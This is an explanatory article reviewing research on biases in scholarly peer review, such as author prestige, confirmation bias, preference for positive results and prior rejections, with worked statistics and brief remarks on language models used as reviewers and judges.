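# Documented biases of peer reviewers, and which of them appear in AI judges

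## How peer review works and what counts as a bias

Peer review is the practice of asking experts to judge scholarly work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. The experts are usually researchers in the same field. They seldom repeat the experiments, and they cannot know whether anyone will care about the result in ten years. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes their task as a kind of prediction, in which reviewers estimate the merit of new work from its methods, its argument and its fit with existing knowledge, because its true quality shows only later, if at all. Things that have nothing to do with the work, such as the author's fame, sex or country, can also influence their judgment. Researchers have spent about fifty years trying to measure how often this happens and how large the effect is.

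### From submission to decision

A biologist who submits a manuscript to a journal may attach a list of reviewers she would like and a list of scientists who should not see the work. *A Troubled Tradition*, in American Scientist, describes this as a common habit. The editor reads the paper first and can reject it immediately. If it looks promising, the editor sends it to a few members of the editorial board or outside experts, who work unpaid. Each of them writes a report on the paper's strengths and flaws and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The recommendations are advisory, and the editor makes the final decision. Heesen (2018) notes that this gives editors a good deal of influence over what work a field pays attention to.

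In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. The editor, who makes the decision, sees everyone's name in both cases. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for publishers, uses "triple anonymized" for journals that hide the names from the editor too. NISO prefers "anonymized" to "blind", but most of the research on bias uses "blind". Ballantyne and Celniker argue in *No Peeking* that blinding should be the default in science because it supports impartiality, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about when, how much and why to do it.

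Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which divide the editor's job among several people. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handled them. About 17,900 reviewers scored the papers, many of them authors who had to review because they had submitted papers themselves. The 1,728 area chairs recruited reviewers, read the reviews, led the discussion of each paper and recommended acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs examined the borderline cases, and four program chairs made the final decisions. Other conferences add a stage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that at AAAI-26, a large double-blind conference on artificial intelligence, every paper got at least two human reviews in a first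 phase. Only papers that the senior committee members and area chairs promoted went on to more reviews, a reply from the authors and a final discussion.

Now suppose the biologist applies for a grant. Her proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so the reviewers have even less evidence to judge it by. An official at the funding agency, often called a program officer, picks outside experts to rate the proposal and comment on it. Many agencies also convene a panel to discuss and rank the proposals. The agency then funds proposals from the top of the list until the money runs out, at a point called the funding line. Grant reviewers usually know who is applying, since the applicant's record is part of the case for funding her. Some programs set out to choose people rather than projects, and Boudreau cites the MacArthur Fellowships and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's investigator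 awards as examples.

### Scores and cut-offs

Most reviewers give each paper a numerical score. ICML's scale ran from 1 to 6, and in one arm of an experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average scores of 1,686 papers had a mean of 3.31 and a standard deviation of 0.74. A standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average, which here is between 2.57 and 4.05. Studies of bias often report their results in standard deviations so that results from a six-point scale can be compared with those from a hundred-point one.

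A small bias in scores can have a considerable effect on which papers are accepted. The conference accepted 27% of those 1,686 papers. Under the simplifying assumptions that scores followed a bell curve and the chairs accepted every paper above a fixed score, the cut-off would have been about 3.76. If prejudice lowered one group's scores by 0.07 points (a tenth of a standard deviation), its acceptance rate would fall from 27% to a little under 24%, even though its papers were just like the rest. About one in eight of the group's papers that deserved acceptance would be rejected. Real chairs also consider the reviews and discussion, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

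### Bias and plain disagreement

Bias is a failure of impartiality, in which something other than the merit under review changes the reviewer's verdict. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as a direct causal effect of one thing on another that people consider unjustified. Data can help establish the effect, but the two stress that whether it is unjustified is an ethical question that data cannot settle. For example, a researcher's track record ought to count when a foundation is choosing fellows but not when a journal is checking a proof. In their survey of the research, *Bias in peer review*, Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) noted that anyone who alleges bias has some ideal of review in mind, and that this ideal is open to argument. They also doubted that the evidence at the time established many of the alleged biases.

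Lee and Schunn argue in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* that reviewers who share the same public standards can still apply them in ways that unintentionally reproduce social bias.

Reviewers also disagree for reasons that favor nobody in particular. In a 1981 study that Boudreau recounts, the sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole and their colleague Gary Simon tested this at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 150 proposals on which the NSF had already decided, half of them funded and half near misses, and had about a dozen new experts rate each one. The old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The new ratings would have reversed 25 to 30% of the funding decisions. Luck therefore mattered a lot to applicants, although the near misses meant that the sample included many close calls.

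However, the experiment does not test for bias. The applicants' names were on the proposals both times, so if both sets of reviewers had favored famous applicants, their ratings would have agreed more.

Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a bias the reviewers share. Suppose each reviewer's score differs from a paper's merit by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The average of n independent scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√n points, which is half a point with four reviewers and a quarter of a point with sixteen. If reviewers also score papers from little-known universities half a point too low on average, the expected average score for such a paper is half a point too low with either number of reviewers.

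Competent reviewers can disagree for good reasons. Boudreau points out that experts with different training notice different things in the same paper, especially in work at the edge of a field. The philosopher Carole Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, also argues that low agreement is not necessarily a flaw.

### Why acceptance rates do not settle the matter

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups of authors, whatever its cause. Traag and Waltman use the word more narrowly, for a causal effect with an injustice somewhere along its path. A journal can easily find a disparity by counting, but it is hard to show that the disparity reflects a bias. In an invented example, two groups of authors each submit 1,000 papers, some strong and some weak.

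| | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap without bias** | | | |
| Group A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30% |
| Group B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20% |
| **Bias without a gap** | | | |
| Group A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30% |
| Group B | 270 of 600 (45%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 30% |

In the upper half of the table, the reviewers treat equally good papers alike. Group B does worse because it submitted fewer strong papers, perhaps because it had less money or laboratory time. In the lower half, the reviewers accept a quarter fewer of group B's papers at each level of quality, but the overall rates are equal because group B submitted better work. That could easily happen if its members expected harsh treatment and submitted only their best papers. Someone who saw only the overall rates in the last column would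 wrongly infer bias in the upper half and miss it in the lower half.

Many studies report such gaps as an odds ratio. A group's odds of acceptance are its acceptances divided by its rejections, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. In the upper half of the table, group A's odds are 300 to 700 and group B's are 200 to 800, which gives an odds ratio of 1.71. Group A's papers are only 1.5 times as likely to be accepted, though, because their acceptance rate is 30% and group B's is 20%.

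Researchers cannot directly observe the quality of a real paper, so they use statistical controls to compare similar cases, for instance authors with the same number of past publications. Traag and Waltman warn that adding such controls indiscriminately can make the comparison less accurate. If earlier reviewers treated group B unfairly, a member of group B with ten publications has probably done better work than a member of group A with ten. A study that treats the two as equals may miss a current bias against the member of group B.

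The stage at which the unfairness occurs also matters. If group B's papers are weaker because its members get less research money, a journal that reserves places for them will close the gap in its own figures without fixing the gap in funding.

### The Matthew effect

The modern worry about prestige goes back to *The Matthew Effect in Science*, an article the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published in *Science* in 1968. Merton drew on scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks, and on interviews with Nobel laureates by his colleague Harriet Zuckerman. The laureates repeatedly told Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says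 those who have will be given more and those who have not will lose even what they have. He gave the laureates' accounts some weight because they benefited from the unfairness they described.

The historian Margaret Rossiter later drew on the second half of the verse. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* (1993), she proposed the name "Matilda effect", after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage, for the habit of denying women scientists credit for their work.

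Most of Merton's article is about credit for work already in print, and he saw some use in the effect because scientists cannot read everything and a well-known name helps an important result get noticed. On reviewing itself, he had little more than stories. In one, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science received a paper by the eminent physicist Lord Rayleigh with his name missing. The committee took the author for a crank and rejected the paper, but found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton could not tell how often editors and referees behaved like this, and he called the subject "largely a matter of anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

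A more charitable reading is that the committee was unsure of a strange paper and sensibly took Rayleigh's name as evidence in the paper's favor, since he had been right about a great deal. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

### Artificial intelligence, and the kinds of evidence

The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, have begun to review papers. At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review from an AI system, labeled as such and without a score, alongside the human reviews. In a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of those under a complete ban on language models admitted to using them. Language models also judge the answers of other models. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot gives good advice has no answer key, so the developer asks people,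 or another language model, to score the answers or pick the better of two. These judges are in much the same position as a journal's reviewers, and their verdicts may depend on the wrong things for similar reasons. A model can also pick up the habits of the people it learns from. In *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment*, Kousha and Thelwall (2022) expected a system trained on reviewers' scores to learn some of the reviewers' biases, though it could not directly learn a gender bias if nobody told it the authors' gender.

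The strongest evidence on human reviewers comes from experiments in which researchers change one detail of a manuscript, or randomly choose which reviewers see the authors' names, and compare the verdicts. Boudreau found only 52 published studies up to 2025 that had tested any change in a working review system. Most other research uses records from journals and funders, which cover far more decisions but make causes harder to establish.

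## Experiments that change one detail of a manuscript

To test whether an author's name sways reviewers, a researcher can print the name on some copies of a paper, leave it off the rest, and send the copies to different reviewers. The same method works for a paper's results or its history. If the researcher assigns the copies at random, the groups of reviewers should be about equally strict and expert on average. Since the copies are otherwise identical, if one group judges the paper more favorably, the reason is either the altered detail or chance. The researcher doesn't need to know how good the paper is, which removes the main difficulty with comparing acceptance rates.

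To judge whether chance could explain a difference, researchers usually calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the changed detail had no effect.

The method has drawbacks. An editor normally needs two or three reviewers for a paper, whereas an experiment may need a hundred, so most researchers have used a single manuscript. They also have to hide the purpose of the experiment from the reviewers, and often the fact that the paper is invented. And it is hard to change only one thing. Boudreau points out that reviewers who see an obscure affiliation will guess at the author's ability, training and resources, so changing the affiliation changes those guesses too.

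### Published papers under invented names

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) is the most famous study of this kind and one of the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal, and gave them invented authors and affiliations, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. All 12 journals let reviewers see who the authors were.

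Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized an article, which ended the test for three of the 12 articles. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, in many cases citing "serious methodological flaws".

Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, described the study as a proposal to 22 professors, most of whom edited leading journals, and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, they predicted that the journals would detect 66% of the articles and reject 42% of those they reviewed. The journals actually detected 25% and rejected 89% of those they reviewed.

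However, Peters and Ceci had no control group, because they did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names. The journals also rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection, independently of the others, the journals would reject at least eight of them about 44% of the time. The result is therefore close to what nine ordinary submissions would have received.

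But each article had already passed review at the same journal, so consistent reviewers should have accepted well over a fifth of them. Either the new names hurt the articles or the original acceptances had depended heavily on luck. Armstrong thought bias was the better explanation, but he asked for a replication at journals that hide authors' names, where a similar rejection rate would point to chance. He also noticed that the one accepted article was submitted under a common male name, Wade Johnston, with an affiliation at the University of North Dakota. Eight of nine colleagues he asked picked that university as the most prestigious of the six institutions in the study. But the journals rejected another article with the same affiliation, so this is only weak evidence that the name or affiliation helped.

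Boudreau adds other explanations. The articles had aged, so their findings may have looked less new and their references out of date. A reviewer who suspected that an article was already in print may have recommended rejection without saying why. Peters and Ceci had planned a second half, resubmitting rejected manuscripts under the names of well-known authors, but had to cut it short after editors detected the study and institutions intervened. Without that half, the study shows that a journal can easily reject an article it has already published, but not how much the names affected the decision.

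### Famous authors shown or hidden

Kanu Okike and his colleagues ran a cleaner test at the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* and published it in 2016. They invented a paper about communication and safety during surgery. Its supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016). The researchers randomly chose which reviewers saw these names, and 119 reviewers returned a report.

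Of the reviewers who saw the authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not (p = 0.02). According to Flemming, in *Does author prestige influence peer review?*, the reviewers had earlier agreed to take part in a study but did not know that this manuscript was part of it. With 62 reviewers in one group and 57 in the other, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 34 percentage points.

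Okike discussed the details in an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Reviewers who saw the names rated the methods and results about one point higher on a 10-point scale, although these were the same in both versions. The team had also planted five subtle errors in the paper, and both groups found fewer than one on average. This gives no sign that the famous names made reviewers less alert, but with so few errors caught, the experiment was unlikely to reveal such an effect.

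A reader of Retraction Watch pointed out that nobody in the experiment reviewed the paper under an unknown author's name. The reviewers may have been impressed by the two presidents, or they may simply be kinder to authors they can picture. An older experiment at the medical journal *BMJ*, which Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published in 1998 and Boudreau describes, makes the second explanation seem less likely. Godlee's team also sent one paper to many reviewers, with the names shown to some and hidden from others, and the reviewers who saw the names were if anything more likely to recommend rejection.

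### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested an unknown name as well in *Nobel and novice*. Two of them, Vernon L. Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations, while Inoua was just starting his career and had 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University in California, so affiliation could not explain a difference in how reviewers treated them. The team had not posted the paper online or presented it anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

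The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. The team drew them from a list of people who had recently published in 29 journals and assigned each to one of five conditions. In two conditions, the invitation and the manuscript named the same single author, either Smith or Inoua. In the other three, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or no author. The team put everyone at an institution in the same condition so that colleagues would not discover the experiment by comparing notes.

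The name in the invitation affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper, before they had read it. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the email named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between Smith and the anonymous invitation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the small difference between the anonymous invitation and Inoua could easily be (p = 0.32). Editors can therefore find reviewers more easily when the author is famous.

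It also means that the people who agree to review a paper under Smith's name may differ from those who agree to review it under Inoua's. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues based their main comparison of verdicts on the 313 reviewers who had accepted an anonymous invitation. These reviewers learned the author's name only when they opened the manuscript, if at all.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
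|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

If an editor sent the paper to two such reviewers, chosen independently, both would recommend rejection about 5% of the time with Smith's name on it, 23% with no name and 43% with Inoua's. The first round matters a lot at this journal, because 93% of the manuscripts that the editors sent back for revision between 2018 and 2020 were eventually published.

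The reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper, and their answers to all six were more favorable when they saw Smith's name. With Inoua's name, their answers to three of the questions were clearly less favorable than for the anonymous version. One of the three was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, although every reviewer had the same ones.

Huber and colleagues think it unlikely that the reviewers were favoring a friend. Few can have known Smith personally, and he would never learn who had written which report. The team compares the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone tends to make people rate that person's other qualities highly too. Reviewers may also have deliberately used Smith's record as evidence about a paper they found hard to judge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The reviewers' experience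 made no difference to their verdicts, so the effect was not confined to beginners.

Reviewers judged the novice Inoua's paper less harshly when the invitation named him than when they first saw his name on the manuscript, perhaps because people with little interest in an unknown author had already declined the invitation that named him. With his name in the invitation, their verdicts were not significantly harsher than those on the anonymous paper. Smith's advantage remained large whether or not the invitation named him.

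An experiment on one paper in one field can show that an author's name changes the verdict, and by how much in that case, but not the average effect across papers. Smith is one of the most famous economists, and most authors who benefit from their reputation are much less well known. Reviewers who saw no name were also split almost evenly on whether to reject this paper, whereas a brilliant or hopeless one might have got the same verdict from nearly everybody, whatever the name. The names Smith and Inoua may also suggest different national or ethnic origins, so fame may not explain the whole gap between them. Trials that hide the names on hundreds of real submissions give a better idea of the typical effect, although researchers cannot control how famous the authors are.

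### The same methods with different findings

Researchers have used the same design to change a paper's results. A reviewer who holds a theory may go easier on a study that supports it, which is a form of confirmation bias. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested this on behaviorists, psychologists who considered reward very important in shaping behavior. At the time, some of their colleagues believed that rewarding a child for an activity could make the child less interested in it once the rewards stopped, which most behaviorists firmly denied.

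Mahoney invented an experiment in which preschool children received toys for solving puzzles. He sent a manuscript describing it to 75 people who had reviewed for a leading behaviorist journal, and 67 returned a review. In some copies, the rewarded children stayed interested after the toys stopped, as behaviorists would expect. In others, he swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, so that the same data counted against behaviorism. The introduction and methods were identical in all copies.

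On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the results suited behaviorism and 2.4 when they did not. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between acceptance with moderate revisions and either major revisions or rejection. One reviewer of the version that suited behaviorism called it "a very fine study". A reviewer of the other version saw "so many problems" that it was hard to know which to raise first.

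The most telling result came from a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section said that eight children had been divided into equal groups of three, which is impossible, and the table of results showed 12 children. Only 25% of the reviewers who liked the results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who did not like them. Both versions of the manuscript reported an equally clear effect, so a general preference for clear findings cannot explain the difference.

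However, these percentages come from small groups, 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. Boudreau warns that with so few people, a handful of strict reviewers in one group could have produced much of the gap. Reviewers who read the same version also disagreed a good deal. They had expected their recommendations to agree at about 0.72, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal instead of asking them beforehand.

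A reviewer with good grounds for expecting one result may reasonably suspect a mistake when a study finds the opposite, and so read it more closely. This is a fair defense of the reviewers who found the error, but a much weaker defense of those who let the error through because they liked the conclusion, since a journal's readers would want it caught in both versions.

Two other groups read ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against behaviorism. Reviewers were harsh on both versions, and the interpretation made no clear difference. A last group saw no results, and its average recommendation was 3.4, slightly better than for results that agreed with the reviewers' views. Mahoney suggested that journals could ask reviewers to judge a study's question and methods before seeing its results. He admitted that this would not solve everything, because his reviewers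 had agreed even less about those parts of the paper than about the rest.

Reviewers also prefer positive results to null ones, and this preference does not depend on what they believe. Emerson and colleagues tested it in 2010 with two versions of an invented clinical trial, one that found a difference on its main outcome and one that found none. They sent these to 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 replied. The reviewers recommended publishing the positive version in 97.3% of cases and the null version in 80.0%.

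The team had planted five errors in each version. Reviewers caught an average of 0.41 of them in the positive paper and about twice as many, 0.85, in the null one. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, at 8.24 against 7.53, although Science News' *Journal bias* confirms that the two sections matched word for word. Sloppy measurement can hide a real effect, so reviewers have some reason to check the methods when a trial finds no difference. But this trial was well designed in both versions, and a null result from such a trial is useful to doctors.

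This experiment was much larger than Mahoney's, and its results on scrutiny were in the same direction. Later work suggests that the preference for positive results may be weaker than it looked. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports on a field experiment in psychology whose researchers had registered their plan in advance. They sent out dummy submissions and found that reviewers favored statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would seldom produce, but not by a huge margin. Earlier studies had mostly found larger effects. The same preference may have inflated those estimates, since a study that finds a dramatic bias is easier to publish than one that finds nothing.

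Records of real submissions don't settle whether journals favor positive results. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for studies with positive results as for those with negative results, after adjustment for differences in design and quality. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with either no bias or a substantial one. Authors also complicate the comparison by choosing what to submit. If they abandon their weaker negative studies, the negative studies that reach a journal will be better than average, and equal publication rates could hide a bias against them.

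### Papers with a past rejection

Reviewers do not react to every detail. Boudreau describes a 2019 trial in which John and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of reviewers about the authors' conflicts of interest. The reviewers said such conflicts mattered and they could correct for them, but the disclosure did not change their ratings, even when authors had a financial stake in the result.

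In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues found that telling reviewers about an earlier rejection changed their ratings. They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, and asked each to review one machine-learning paper. Those who wrote a good review would get a place as a reviewer for ICML. Every paper had a short checklist about the submission on its first page. For about half of the reviewers, picked at random, the checklist also included a statement that NeurIPS, another top machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper the year before.

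The team used 19 papers, so the result does not depend on the peculiarities of one manuscript. For each paper, they calculated the difference between the average score from reviewers who had seen the notice and the average from those who had not, then averaged these differences over all the papers. Among the 133 reviewers, those who knew of a rejection scored papers 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30 points lower. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the team shuffled the two groups of reviewers within each paper 10,000 times and recalculated it. Fewer than 4% of the shuffles produced a difference as large.

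Reviewers who knew about the rejection gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance. Their marks for originality fell less, and that difference could have been chance. When comparing two reviewers of the same paper, only one of whom knew about the rejection, the one who knew gave the higher score about 42% of the time, counting ties as half. If knowing had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

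This effect is modest, but it could matter for papers near the cut-off. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where reviewers used a four-point scale. Papers with an average score of 2.67 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33. When a paper has three reviewers, one of them can cause that difference by lowering their score by one point. The figures show how steeply acceptance rose with score near the cut-off, but they don't measure how much a lost point would hurt a given paper's chances, because some of the higher-scoring papers were no doubt better.

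An earlier rejection is some evidence that a paper is weak, so reviewers can reasonably consider it, but a second conference wants a fresh opinion. Reviewers often disagree, so some good papers will be rejected the first time by chance, and if the next reviewers defer to that decision, a second rejection becomes more likely. In 2020, the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to put the old reviews before the paper, where reviewers would see them first. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organizers could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own view.

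Their reviewers were all beginners, and more senior researchers may be harder to influence. But beginners do a lot of the reviewing in this field. The team estimated that about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior volunteers, and every paper had at least one.

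## Randomized trials of hiding authors' names

A few journals and conferences have run trials to measure how much names matter across their ordinary submissions, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and showing them to others. The researchers cannot change who wrote a paper, so they check whether the gap between two groups of authors, such as those at famous and obscure universities, changes when reviewers can see the names.

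### Drawing lots for papers or for reviewers

A journal can randomly choose which papers have their authors' names hidden. All the reviewers of a paper then work under the same rule, so researchers can follow the paper through to the editor's decision. But the two groups of papers will differ in quality by chance, and it takes many papers for these differences to average out.

A conference can instead randomly assign reviewers, so that each paper gets some who see the authors' names and some who don't. Researchers can then compare verdicts on the same paper, so they need fewer papers. But they can't measure how hiding names affects the final decision, because whoever makes it has read both kinds of review.

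Both designs measure how much showing the names helps one group minus how much it helps the other. If the first group leads only because it writes better papers, its lead should be just as large when the names are hidden. A change in the gap means the names influenced reviewers, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were wrong to consider them.

### The American Economic Review

*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports the first large trial, which a leading economics journal ran after a committee of the American Economic Association raised the concern that single-blind review might hurt women. The trial covered 1,498 papers from two years in the late 1980s, and the journal hid the authors' names on every other one. Referees were more critical of the papers without names, and the journal accepted fewer of them.

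Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report that the journal accepted 15% of men's papers when referees saw the names and 11% when they did not. Women's acceptance rate was 3.8 percentage points below men's when referees saw the names and one point below when they did not. Showing the names therefore raised acceptance by about four points for men and a little over one for women, widening the gap by 2.8 points in the direction the committee had feared. But women had submitted few papers, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Blank concluded that double-blind review was unlikely to raise women's acceptance rate substantially.

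Hiding names made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, colleges or low-ranked universities. Authors at universities just below the top and those outside academia did worse when their names were hidden, and in some groups the acceptance rate fell by more than seven percentage points. A simple bias toward the most prestigious universities would not produce this pattern. Largent and Snodgrass point out that editors' judgment matters most in the middle, so perhaps a respectable affiliation helped borderline papers get accepted.

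The editors cared more about the overall drop. Orley Ashenfelter, who edited the journal, had not expected the refereeing rule to affect which papers were accepted. According to Laband, in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, he thought this finding had persuaded the board to adopt double-blind review, even though the nature of any bias was still unclear. The association dropped the policy at all its journals in July 2011, saying that search engines had made anonymity hard to maintain and that the process added to administrative costs. Crooked Timber's *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review* (2011) reprints the announcement.

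### The WSDM conference

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) report a trial covering 500 papers at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the 242 reviewers into those who could see authors' names and those who could not, and gave each paper two reviewers of each kind. They had considered splitting the papers instead, but decided that an author could fairly complain of losing a place because of the random assignment. Once the reviews were in, everyone saw the names, and the trial ended before the discussions and final decisions.

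Before reading any papers closely, reviewers at this conference look through the submissions and bid for the ones they would like to review. Those who saw the authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who did not. They also favored papers from top universities and companies, with odds of bidding 1.13 and 1.17 times as high, respectively. In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017), Tomkins and Heavlin suggest that reviewers become more engaged when they can't see the names. Reviewers who couldn't see them may also just have had less information for ruling papers out.

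To measure favoritism in the reviews themselves, the team needed some idea of how good each paper was, and used the verdicts of its two double-blind reviewers. They then modeled the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance. Leaving out a few terms with little effect, the fitted model was:

log(odds) = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + 0.74 × top company − 0.25 × female author

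Quality is the double-blind reviewers' score, measured in standard deviations. Each of the other terms is 1 if the description fits at least one author and 0 if not. Raising e to a coefficient gives the odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.49 is an odds ratio of 1.63.

| At least one author is | Papers | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
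| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | +0.61 standard deviations |
| At a top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | +0.57 |
| At a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | +0.92 |
| A woman | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | −0.31 |

If a paper would otherwise have had a 30% chance of a favorable review, these ratios imply a 41% chance with a famous author and a 47% chance with an author from a top company. Authors counted as famous if they had at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at WSDM, and only 57 did. The top companies were Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and Google, where Tomkins and Heavlin worked.

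The estimate for women is compatible with no effect. Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with estimates from earlier studies and found a statistically significant effect against women, but some of those earlier studies were not randomized.

Reviewers who saw the authors' names gave about the same scores on average as reviewers who didn't, whereas at the economics journal, seeing the names made reviewers kinder overall. The conference switched to double-blind review the following year.

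### A noisy measure of quality

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this analysis can find a bias where there is none if its measure of paper quality is imprecise. The quality scores from the two double-blind reviewers of a WSDM paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of the paper's quality.

Suppose that top universities submit better papers on average, and that two papers, one from a top university and one from elsewhere, get the same double-blind score. Scores are partly luck, and given that difference in average quality, the top university's paper was probably a little unlucky and the other a little lucky. A perfectly fair single-blind reviewer will then tend to prefer the top university's paper, and in the model that preference will appear as an effect of the university's name.

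The average of two scores that correlate at 0.38 has a reliability of 2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38), or 0.55, which means that 55% of its variation reflects the paper itself. Under simple assumptions, controlling for this average removes roughly 55% of a true difference in quality between two groups, and the remaining 45% looks like bias. For this alone to produce the WSDM results, papers from famous authors or top universities would have to be better than the rest by about 0.7 standard deviations of the quality score, and papers from top companies by about 1.1. Those gaps would be large, and smaller ones would inflate the estimates of bias but not fully explain them.

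In simulations without any bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time could give one half the time or more. Larger samples made this worse because they made the spurious difference easier to detect.

They also objected to the bidding. The single-blind reviewers could see authors' names when they bid on papers. If the reviewers who like to bid on famous authors happen to be lenient, famous authors will get lenient reviewers, even if no reviewer changes a score because of a name. Tomkins and colleagues had acknowledged this problem themselves.

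Stelmakh and colleagues proposed a different trial. Reviewers bid on papers without seeing authors' names, and the organizers assign two reviewers to each paper, then randomly choose which of the two will see the names. The analysis uses only the pairs who disagree about acceptance. Without bias, the reviewer who saw the names should be the more favorable one about half the time, whether the paper comes from a famous university or an obscure one. If that share is clearly higher for papers from famous universities, seeing the names is making reviewers favor them. This test doesn't require an estimate of how good the papers are. Stelmakh and colleagues took no position on whether WSDM's reviewers were biased.

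### Functional Ecology

A journal that randomly chooses which papers show their authors' names does not need a measure of quality either. *Functional Ecology*, a journal of the British Ecological Society, ran such a trial from 2019 to 2022. Authors had to submit their papers without names, and the journal then added the names back to the title pages of a randomly chosen half (British Ecological Society, *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*). The trial included about 3,700 papers (Fox, 2023, *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*). Many of these never reached a reviewer, and the comparison of reviews is based on 1,432.

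Fox and two fellow editors published the results in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023). As at the *American Economic Review*, papers did worse on average without names, getting lower ratings and fewer invitations to revise. Nearly all of the loss fell on authors in richer countries, which the team identified by the United Nations' human development index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy. Authors from richer and poorer countries did about equally well when names were hidden. Showing the names helped authors from richer countries a lot and made no difference for the others. The team found similar results when it compared countries by English proficiency.

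Reviewers therefore gave some authors a bonus and did not mark the others down. This still puts authors in poorer countries at a disadvantage, because papers compete for a limited number of places.

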